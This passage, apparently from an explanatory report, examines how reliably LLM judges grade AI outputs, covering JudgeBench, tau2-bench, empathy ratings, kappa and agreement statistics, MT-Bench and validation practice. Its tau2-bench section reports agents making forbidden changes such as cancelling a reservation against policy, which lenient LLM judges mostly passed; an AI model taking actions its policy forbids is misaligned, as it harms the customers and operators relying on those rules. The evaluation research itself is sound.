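| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.8% | 54.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4% | 42.9% | 64.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o's best category was mathematics, where it got 42 of 56 pairs right, and its worst was knowledge. Tan and colleagues tested 15 judges with this prompt, counting o3-mini's three levels of reasoning effort separately. Mathematics was the best or joint best category for nine of them and the weakest for none. These results don't support the common claim that LLM judges are generally weakest in mathematics.

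This is compatible with GPT-4's failures in 2023. Tan and colleagues' prompt told the judge to write its own solution before analysing the two answers, much like the remedy that worked for Zheng and colleagues. One of the two answers was also always correct, so the judge only had to choose between them, whereas LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers could both be wrong. The JudgeBench categories come from different tests of unequal difficulty, so the table can't show that mathematics is generally easier to grade than exam knowledge.

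The last two rows show reasoning models, and their scores suggest that longer reasoning helps much more in some categories than in others. All six reasoning judges, again counting o3-mini three times, scored lowest in knowledge. Reasoning for longer can help a judge trace a program or recheck a deduction, but it may not supply a legal rule or a chemical fact that the judge never learned.

Judges also seem to have particular trouble judging questions that they answer unreliably themselves. When Tan and colleagues built pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead of GPT-4o's, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, though only from 57% to 54%, so some of Claude's drop came from the new pairs being harder overall.

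### Why coding and mathematics differ

Tan and colleagues also asked four of the models to solve the problems themselves. The table compares the share of problems each model solved with its accuracy as a judge.

| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
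| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The original paper gives Llama 63.3% for solving mathematics and 67.9% for reasoning, but these seem to be swapped. With 56 mathematics questions and 98 reasoning questions, 67.9% can only be 38 of the 56, and 63.3% can only be 62 of the 98.

Every model was better at solving the coding problems than at judging answers to them. If GPT-4o had judged correctly whenever it could solve the problem, and otherwise guessed at random in each answer order, it would have scored about 80% in coding (73.8% plus a quarter of the remaining 26.2%), but it scored 59.5%. The same calculation for mathematics gives 69%, and it scored 75%.

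Tan and colleagues conclude that programs are harder to evaluate, while logical errors in mathematics are generally easier to spot. I suspect much of the difference arises because a competition problem usually has a short final answer, so a judge that has solved it can check which of the two responses matches. Writing a correct program helps the judge much less, because two correct programs can look completely different. A plain LLM judge can't run the programs it is comparing, so it still has to trace what each one does.

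If so, the advantage in mathematics should disappear for proofs. Every attempt to prove that √2 is irrational ends with the same conclusion, so the grader has to find the step that fails. RewardBench, an older benchmark, pairs correct proofs with incorrect ones and correct programs with buggy ones. Tan and colleagues report that the best models score up to 97% on these pairs, but suspect that the models had seen much of the material in training. The high score is therefore weak evidence that judges can check a new proof.

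*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a less encouraging study, in which LLM judges found only 45% of the defects in an AI agent's steps when the final answer was correct. The judges were reviewing records of agents' actions rather than proofs, but the difficulty is similar, since a correct final answer gives no hint that an earlier step was bad.

Code review raises the same problem, because a program that passes every test can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. Some faults may be plain errors, while others depend on the project's conventions. Im also cites a 2026 study by Chou, in which LLM judges of code quality agreed with one another only moderately, with intraclass correlations of 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect consistency. The attitude the prompt asked them to adopt also had a large effect. The study didn't compare the judges with maintainers,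 but judges that disagree this much can't all agree closely with the same maintainer.

### A judge that rarely fails anything

Im's own experiment used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their records. A written policy sets out what the agent may do. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. In one episode, the agent cancelled a flight reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark failed the episode, but an LLM judge that read the transcript passed it.

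Im ran 2,160 episodes and had GPT-4.1 mini judge each transcript twice. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. In almost all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the benchmark. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark had failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark had passed.

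The benchmark's scoring isn't perfect either, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing any of the automatic verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled each request correctly. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, Im estimated that the benchmark agreed with the human labels 82% of the time and the judge 58%. When the judge and the benchmark disagreed, the judge was therefore probably wrong in most cases. The human reviewers found 11 episodes in which the agent had made a change it should not have made at all, and 55 in which it had done everything right. The table shows how stronger judges did on these episodes when they could read the full transcripts.

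| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement on correct handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, was clearly better than the older judges but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Giving it the policy, which contained the rule the agent had broken, made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

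The rule-based check compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one happened. It did at least as well as any of the judges on correct handling, although the comparison with them favours it somewhat, because it uses information from the benchmark about whether a change was called for, which the judges didn't have. It also can't detect a change of the right kind with the wrong details, such as a flight booked for the wrong day.

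A lenient judge will look more accurate in categories where agents succeed more often. Measured against the benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini accepted 98.5% of the good episodes and rejected only 7.7% of the bad ones. At those rates, it would agree with the benchmark about 80% of the time if agents succeeded in 80% of episodes, and about 35% of the time if they succeeded in 30%, even though it would be equally poor at detecting failures in both cases. This may help explain why agreement in Im's data ranged from 49% for one agent in the airline tasks to 68% for another in the shop tasks. Without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of shop episodes.

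The judge's consistency could easily have been mistaken for accuracy. On other tasks, judges don't even give consistent verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. When the same setup was run again, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point. A stable category score can therefore hide many verdicts that change between runs.

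### When people disagree too

For questions without one right answer, a natural standard is how well experts agree with one another. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, applied this standard to 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, crowd raters and three LLMs rated each conversation using one of four frameworks, which together had 21 dimensions.

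The kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across dimensions. This version of kappa penalises near misses less than large disagreements. The table shows some of the dimensions, with the range of kappa for the three pairs of experts.

| Dimension | Between two experts | Between the judge and the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62–0.73 | 0.86 |
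| Exploring their experiences and feelings | 0.74–0.84 | 0.76 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.69–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Fluency | 0.11–0.41 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.44–0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35–0.51 | 0.17 |

Experts agreed most on behaviour they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less when they had to infer whether the supporter had understood the other person. The judge also tended to agree more with the experts on dimensions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 dimensions, the correlation between these two kinds of agreement was 0.67, so agreement between experts accounts for a bit less than half of the variation in the judge's agreement with them.

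The last two rows of the table are exceptions that a single average would hide. Experts agreed moderately well about relevance and about whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, but the judge did not agree well with them, so human disagreement can't fully explain the judge's poor agreement on those dimensions. This matters because a tester might especially want to know whether a chatbot dismisses people's feelings.

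Across all dimensions, the judge's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. But Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's rating, so this doesn't quite mean that Gemini was as good as an expert. In one comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), switching from individual human raters to the average of three raised the judges' correlation with people from 0.42 to 0.52, enough to make the judges look better than the human raters.

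Expert ratings may also differ from how the people receiving support experienced it. In one of the four datasets, the recipients rated the support they had received, and crowd raters matched these ratings better than the experts did on six of nine dimensions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the recipients and crowd raters were both generous, which could make their ratings similar without making either right. Still, a judge that matches experts may be poor at predicting whether someone feels understood.

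Mukherjee and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a judge's reliability depends on the criterion. Five LLM judges and three people graded the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, or 88% of the 0.47 between two people. The average judge-person correlation was only 0.21 on whether the language was acceptable and 0.24 on whether the answer contained made-up claims, or 58% and 66% of the correlations between two people on those criteria. Because the same judges and people graded the same answers, the difference must come from the criteria and how the graders applied them.

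The researchers call the last two criteria subjective. That seems right for acceptable language, but less so for made-up claims, since whether a local clinic exists is a matter of fact. The judges may have lacked the local knowledge to check. On both criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did, so their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

Differences between languages can have the same two causes. A judge may misunderstand a language that was rare in its training data, or its standards for what is polite or useful may differ from local ones. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 computational linguistics papers that mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 that used them to evaluate work in several languages or in low-resource languages. It cites evidence that verdicts are less consistent in such languages, and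 warns that judges often overestimate how well models perform in them. High agreement in English is therefore little reason to trust a judge's scores in a language such as Odia.

### Small criteria and large judgements

Current judges do much better when the tester splits a task into specific questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents follow written instructions for particular skills, a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with human verdicts on about 96% of 941 rubric decisions. Two runs of the same judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the human verdicts. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, the judge checked short true-or-false statements and agreed with the human consensus on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%).

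These figures also vary by type of criterion. On ShellBench's safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. The researchers also didn't compare grades for whole tasks. If a task has ten criteria and the judge is right on each 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Some errors may cancel out in a total score, but if a task must pass every criterion, one wrong fail can change the result.

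Judging a research proposal is at the other extreme, because the judge has to combine many considerations into a prediction about work nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

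Researchers' estimated agreement rate was only 53% before discussion, and 68% after it for preferences they reported holding strongly. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised estimated human agreement to 77%. The benchmark therefore contains choices that researchers found unusually clear, and a model's score on it may not reflect how well the model would do on closer decisions.

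The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Each model's score has a margin of roughly ±10 points, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best on general tests of agents. General progress in AI doesn't seem to have helped much on this task.

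The format may explain part of the models' poor results. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and no web search. With more time, the researchers and the model might both have judged better, though the researchers' preferences might also have changed.

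Models can do well at research tasks that look quite similar to judging ideas in TASTE. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human expert attempts overall, reaching the same results with less than half the computing power. A model in that test can see how an experiment turned out and correct its next one, whereas a judge in TASTE has to predict which idea is better without trying either. This difference resembles the one between writing code and judging it, and is another reason not to infer a model's skill as a judge from its skill at the work.

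### Category gaps that come from the judge

A gap between two category scores may be a gap in the judge rather than in the model. Suppose a model gives correct answers to a share p of the items in a category. If the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the expected score is

score = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p.

Suppose a model is right on 60% of items in both mathematics and coding, and a judge accepts 95% of correct answers in both. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers in mathematics and 40% in coding, the model will score 61% in mathematics and 73% in coding. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model is 12 points better at coding.

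The same errors shrink the measured differences between models. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two models' answers, the gap between their scores is a − b times the true gap. With the judge just described, a true 10-point gap would appear as 8.5 points in mathematics and 5.5 in coding. With GPT-4.1 mini's error rates on tau2-bench, measured against the benchmark's scoring, it would appear as about 0.6 points. Two models could then look equally good in a category because the judge accepts almost every answer.

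Comparing models within a category is usually safer than comparing a model's scores across categories, because a judge's leniency affects all the models. But the ranking can still be wrong if one model makes mistakes that the judge is more likely to miss, or writes in a style that the judge favours. In categories such as empathy, where a and b depend on whose verdict counts as correct, the tester also has to say whose standard the score represents.

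A single agreement rate for the whole benchmark can't rule out any of these problems, since a judge could be excellent on half the categories and poor on the rest. Testers need human grades for a sample from each category they want to report. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends putting more of the human reviews where the judge's ratings predict people's ratings poorly.

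## What it means for a judge to agree with humans

Once people have graded a sample of answers from each category, a tester can compare their grades with the judge's. Testers mostly use four statistics for this, and the same judge can look excellent on one and poor on another.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict | A judge that passes almost everything, if most answers are good |
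| Kappa | Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance | Mistakes that nearly all favour one model |
| Correlation over items | Whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's scores from answer to answer | A judge that scores every answer too high |
| Correlation over models | Whether the judge's average scores put models in the same order as people's | Any number of wrong grades, if they affect all models alike |

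### Agreement rate and kappa

The formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement rate. The other term, p_e, is the rate we would expect if each grader kept the same overall share of passes but handed them out without looking at the answers.

Suppose a judge and a person grade the same answers as pass or fail and agree on 85% of them. If both pass half the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. If both pass 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is only 0.03/0.18, or 0.17.

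| | Both pass half | Both pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and person both pass | 85 | 165 |
| Judge and person both fail | 85 | 5 |
| Only the judge passes | 15 | 15 |
| Only the person passes | 15 | 15 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

In the first case, the judge catches 85 of the 100 answers that the person failed. In the second, it catches 5 of 20. The agreement rate is the same because the second judge gets so many easy passes right.

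Real judges show the same pattern. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compares judges that decided whether a model had reached the correct outcome. In one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna and Command A agreed on 90.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.40. In another, Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 83.7% of items, but with a higher kappa of 0.49. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed by chance on about 84% of items in the first case and 68% in the second.

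Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are correct, not just on the judge. A judge that accepts 85% of correct answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones will be right 85% of the time in any category, but its kappa will be 0.70 where half the answers are correct and 0.46 where 90% are. A tester who compared only the kappas might think the judge was worse in the second category. Reporting the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects) helps, because these don't depend directly on how many answers are correct.

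This is also a reason to be careful with the usual labels for kappa. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) labels values of 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and anything higher "substantial". The judge's agreement in the last example would be substantial in one category and moderate in the other.

Neither statistic is much use if the tester compares judges only with one another. The six main judges in *AgentJudgeBench* graded AI agents' use of software tools. They agreed with each other on 79.1% of verdicts when they could see the correct solution and on 92.6% when they couldn't, and their average kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.56. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the rise to the judges using a narrower range of verdicts without the solution, rather than to real consensus.

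### Good rankings from bad grades

Correlation across items ignores any constant difference between two graders. If a judge scores every answer two points higher than a person does, the two never give the same score, but their correlation is 1.

Correlation over models can hide much more. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Three models that answer 80%, 60% and 40% of items correctly will have expected scores of 60%, 50% and 40%. The ranking is perfect, even though the judge misjudges about a quarter of the answers.

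A much more accurate judge can get the ranking wrong. Suppose model A is right on 60% of items and model B on 62%. The judge grades B perfectly but wrongly passes 3% of A's answers. A then scores 63% and ranks ahead of B, although the judge graded 98.5% of all answers correctly. Ranking models correctly depends on whether the judge's errors are the same for each model.

Testers can check for this directly. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a judge's rating as people's underlying preference plus the effects of features such as length or sentiment, then test whether each effect differs from zero.

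Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, found that graders can rank models well even when they agree only moderately with people on individual answers. They had thirteen graders mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, a task on which people almost always agreed. They used Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, to measure each grader's agreement with people on a scale where 100 is perfect. The small model Mistral 7B scored 66, and a program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response scored 64. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's did.

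The nine models ranged from an untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so some of the ranking was easy. The scores were less reliable than the rankings. Thakur and colleagues report that judges with over 90% agreement with humans could still be off by more than 10 points on a model's score. An error that large requires disagreement on at least 10% of the model's answers, so these judges presumably did much worse on some models than their average agreement suggests.

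Errors can cancel across categories too. Suppose model A should score 70 in coding and 60 in writing, and model B should score 60 and 50. A judge that gives A 62 and 68, and B 66 and 44, gets both averages right (65 and 55) but wrongly ranks B above A in coding. A high correlation with an overall human ranking is therefore weak evidence that any one category score is accurate.

### What the MT-Bench study found

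The best-known evidence that LLM judges agree with people comes from Zheng and colleagues' study of MT-Bench. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers from six models and cast about 3,000 votes. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen graders, such as GPT-4 and a person, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | Only non-tied votes | Ties and inconsistent verdicts counted |
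|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4 and a person, first turn | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, first turn | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a person, second turn | 85% | 66% |
| Two people, second turn | 82% | 67% |

The result usually cited is in the first column, where GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time, more often than they agree with each other. In the second column, the researchers counted ties, and treated GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. Agreement there is 66%. After correcting for the agreement expected from random verdicts, kappa is about 0.70 for the first figure and about 0.49 for the second.

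Leaving out ties removed 484 of the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The published percentages imply that the two agreed on only about a third of those 484, with both calling a tie. Pairs of people agreed no more often on comparisons where at least one of them called a tie. The first column therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases. This probably helps GPT-4, because it removes comparisons where GPT-4 contradicted itself when the answers were swapped, while nobody screened the human votes for the same inconsistency.

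GPT-4's lead over people is also too small to mean much. If every vote were independent, the 4-point lead in the first column would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the real margin is wider because many votes are about the same 80 questions. With ties counted, GPT-4 is 3 points ahead on the first turn and 1 point behind on the second. GPT-4 seems to have agreed with a person about as often as another person did.

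When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably missed a real difference between the answers. But GPT-4 can write a sensible explanation for either verdict, as it did for the two answers about Japanese business etiquette. Being persuaded by its explanation therefore isn't strong evidence that the first vote was wrong.

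Agreement also depended on which models were being compared. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes for pairs of models with similar win rates, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Answers from GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B are easy to tell apart, so including such pairs raises the average. Someone choosing between two close models should expect agreement nearer to 70%, which is a kappa of about 0.40.

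Newer judges have barely changed these results. Norman and colleagues report that their 21 judges reached 79% to 85% agreement on MT-Bench, with kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but with three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their agreement rates leave out human ties while their kappas count them. If so, the best kappa corresponds to roughly 67% agreement with ties counted, about the same as GPT-4's rate in 2023.

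This doesn't mean judges have stopped improving. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same 21 judges have kappas from 0.27 to 0.88, and the newest models are mostly near the top. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench can't separate strong judges well, probably because people disagree so much about its answers.

### The human ceiling

No judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. The highest agreement a judge could be expected to reach, called the human ceiling, is higher than the agreement rate between two people, which testers often use in its place. If 80% of people prefer answer A, two randomly chosen people will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time.

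If a share q of people hold the majority view on a question, two people agree at a rate of q² + (1 − q)², and a judge can agree with people at a rate of at most q. If opinion on MT-Bench were split in the same proportion on every question, the 81% agreement between people would imply a split of 89 to 11 and a ceiling of 89% for the judge. If people were instead unanimous on some questions and evenly divided on the rest, the ceiling would be 81%. GPT-4's 85% is between these two ceilings, so it may still have room to improve even though it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

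Numerical scores need a different calculation. If the scores of two individual raters have a correlation of R₁, the reliability of an average over k raters is

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁),

and the highest correlation to expect between a judge and that average is √R_k. With R₁ = 0.56 and three raters, R₃ is 0.79 and the ceiling is 0.89. Adding raters raises the ceiling, so a tester should compare a judge's correlation with a panel average to this figure, and not to the correlation between two individuals.

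Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-graded items. Their upper bound was the agreement between one person's grades and the combined grades of everyone who rated the item. GPT-4o exceeded this bound on recipe ratings, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.65, so the bound is better understood as how well a typical person agrees with the group than as a limit.

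The models' agreement with people varied widely between datasets. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on a set of answers to clear instructions and −0.24 on one about the safety of conversations. Disagreement among people explains only part of this variation. Agreement between people was just 0.27 on the safety set, but on one set of chat replies it was 0.58, while GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.05. The models sometimes refused to grade sensitive material, and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, which pulls the agreement scores towards zero.

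### The alternative annotator test

Even with a ceiling, a tester has to decide whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no accepted rule for this. They propose a test of whether the judge would be a better choice than recruiting one of the human graders, given how much cheaper it is. The test needs at least three people to grade 50 to 100 items.

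1. **Set one person aside.** The grades of the remaining people become the standard.
2. **Compare on each item.** The judge and the excluded person each get credit for matching the others. Whoever matches more of them wins the item, and if they match equally well, both win.
3. **Count the wins.** This gives the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge.
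4. **Test the difference.** The judge beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, called ε. The allowance represents the time and money that the judge saves, so it can be larger when the people are expensive experts.
5. **Repeat for everyone.** The tester excludes each person in turn and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

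Suppose the judge and one person both win on 72 of 100 items, the judge alone wins on 16, and the person alone wins on 12. The judge then wins on 88% of items and the person on 84%. The judge's 4-point lead has a standard error of 5.3 points, so it could easily be chance. But with an allowance of 10 points, the test only requires evidence that the judge isn't more than 10 points worse. The judge's lead is 14 points above that threshold, or 2.7 standard errors, so it comfortably beats this person by this standard.

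Calderon and colleagues average the judge's shares over all the people and call the result the average advantage probability. This is the chance that the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. It is easier to interpret than a kappa, and testers can use it to compare judges.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one of the four prompting techniques. This overstates how well the models did, because the best of many attempts will sometimes pass by luck. A tester should choose the judge and prompt on one set of items and run the test on another. The tester should also set the allowance before seeing the results, because it can strongly affect whether a judge passes, as the example shows.

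The test can't make up for poor human grades. If three careless graders often disagree, a mediocre judge can match two of them about as well as the third does. A pass also applies only to the kind of item tested, so each category needs its own 50 to 100 items.

### Which people the judge agrees with

A judge's agreement with humans depends on which humans it is compared with, so reporting it as a fixed property of the judge, as researchers often do, can be misleading. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) demonstrates this with SummEval, an older dataset of 1,600 news article summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd raters scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. When Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries, its average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd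 raters.

Each crowd rater's scores had a correlation of more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowd raters weren't answering at random. For coherence, the reliability of the panel average was 0.83 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, which gives ceilings of 0.91 and 0.89. A tester who checked only these figures would have accepted either panel as a standard.

A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd either. The experts' average scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge's did. When Narayanan tried six sizes of the same judge, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

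The two panels seem to have measured different things. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. These crowd ratings are therefore useless for deciding which system writes better summaries. The crowd's scores did depend on the article, perhaps because some articles were more interesting or easier to read, though Narayanan doesn't identify the cause.

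This result comes from one dataset. The experts also had the advantage of seeing each other's first scores before a second round of scoring, which may explain some of their agreement. Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite on their numerical ratings, where every model correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. Their expert and non-expert ratings came largely from different datasets, though, so the kind of task could explain the difference. Narayanan's comparison avoids this problem because both panels rated the same summaries.

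Narayanan's simplest check, which a tester can run on any panel that has graded several models, is whether the human scores differ between models by more than chance. If they don't, either the models are equally good or the panel can't tell them apart. In both cases, a judge's agreement with that panel doesn't show that the judge can rank the models.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

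Sometimes a single person could defend two verdicts on the same item. A sarcastic comment might be toxic or harmless depending on who says it to whom, and the grading instructions may not specify which reading to use. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Raters are usually told to pick one verdict, so their ratings don't show whether another was also defensible.

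Suppose 40% of people think that only "toxic" is a reasonable verdict on a comment, 30% think that only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If everyone in the last group chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick, 60% of people choose "not toxic". If they all choose "toxic" instead, 70% choose "toxic". The majority verdict changes although nobody's opinion has. A judge that chooses differently from the human graders when both verdicts seem reasonable will look inaccurate, even if it rates the same verdicts as reasonable.

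The tester can't fix this afterwards, because a vote of 60% to 40% could come from the people in this example or from people who had no doubts. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people choose, forced choices reveal which verdicts people consider reasonable only if the instructions cover the doubtful cases. The tester can add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable, or let graders tick every verdict they could defend.

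The method used to measure agreement can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small matched people's full sets of reasonable verdicts better than any other judge, but ranked second worst when the comparison used forced choices. Across 11 tasks and nine models, the judge that won under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one the researchers' method selected. The problem should be much smaller for questions with a definite answer.

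Collecting every defensible verdict also lets whoever uses the scores decide how to treat doubtful cases. Using the same human grades, a company that moderates comments for children might remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, while a discussion forum might remove only comments that nobody would defend.

### How often researchers check their judges

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. Of 3,334 papers on generating text, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37.4%) compared it with human grades. The survey also gives a figure of under 8%, which is those 254 papers as a share of all 3,334.

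Many researchers could have compared their judge with human graders with little extra work. Another 179 papers used both without comparing them, and in about three quarters of these, the judge and the humans had graded at least one of the same criteria. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so still only about one in three papers that used a judge validated it.

These counts are approximate, since human checkers agreed with the automatic extraction on 88.9% of a sample of 90 papers. The counts may also be slightly unfair to researchers who relied on someone else's validation of the same judge. But an earlier validation is often a poor substitute for a new one, because a judge validated on one kind of text may do badly on another, as the JUDGE-BENCH results show.

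In 70 papers whose results the researchers extracted by hand, median correlations between judges and people were fairly high for overall quality but around 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, with large differences between studies. Judges also agreed poorly with people about whether a text was useful for its task.

This may be partly because people also disagree with one another. In Kumar and colleagues' empathy study, experts agreed poorly with one another on fluency. Overall scores may also be easier to agree on because different strengths or faults can lead to the same verdict. For example, a judge might give an essay a low score for its structure, while a person gives it a low score for its grammar. Either way, good agreement on overall quality doesn't justify reporting a judge's separate scores for fluency or coherence.

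### What to report for each category

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use LLM judges. Several concern validation, such as whether the test set includes hard cases, whether the tester has checked both validity and reliability, and whether the results include more than an overall average. *LLJ Cards* also warns that matching a reference score is only one part of validity, since the criteria may leave out something important.

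For category scores, a validation report should state the following separately for each category:

- **The people:** how many graded each item, what they knew about the subject, what instructions they had, and whether they saw one another's grades.
- **The items:** how the tester chose them, how many there were, and how many answers the people failed.
- **The judge:** the exact model, prompt and settings, and whether the tester adjusted them using the same items.
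- **Agreement:** the agreement rate and kappa with confidence intervals, including how ties and inconsistent verdicts counted.
- **Types of error:** sensitivity and specificity, both overall and for each model if there are enough items.
- **The human comparison:** how well people agreed with each other on the same items under the same rules, and the ceiling this implies.
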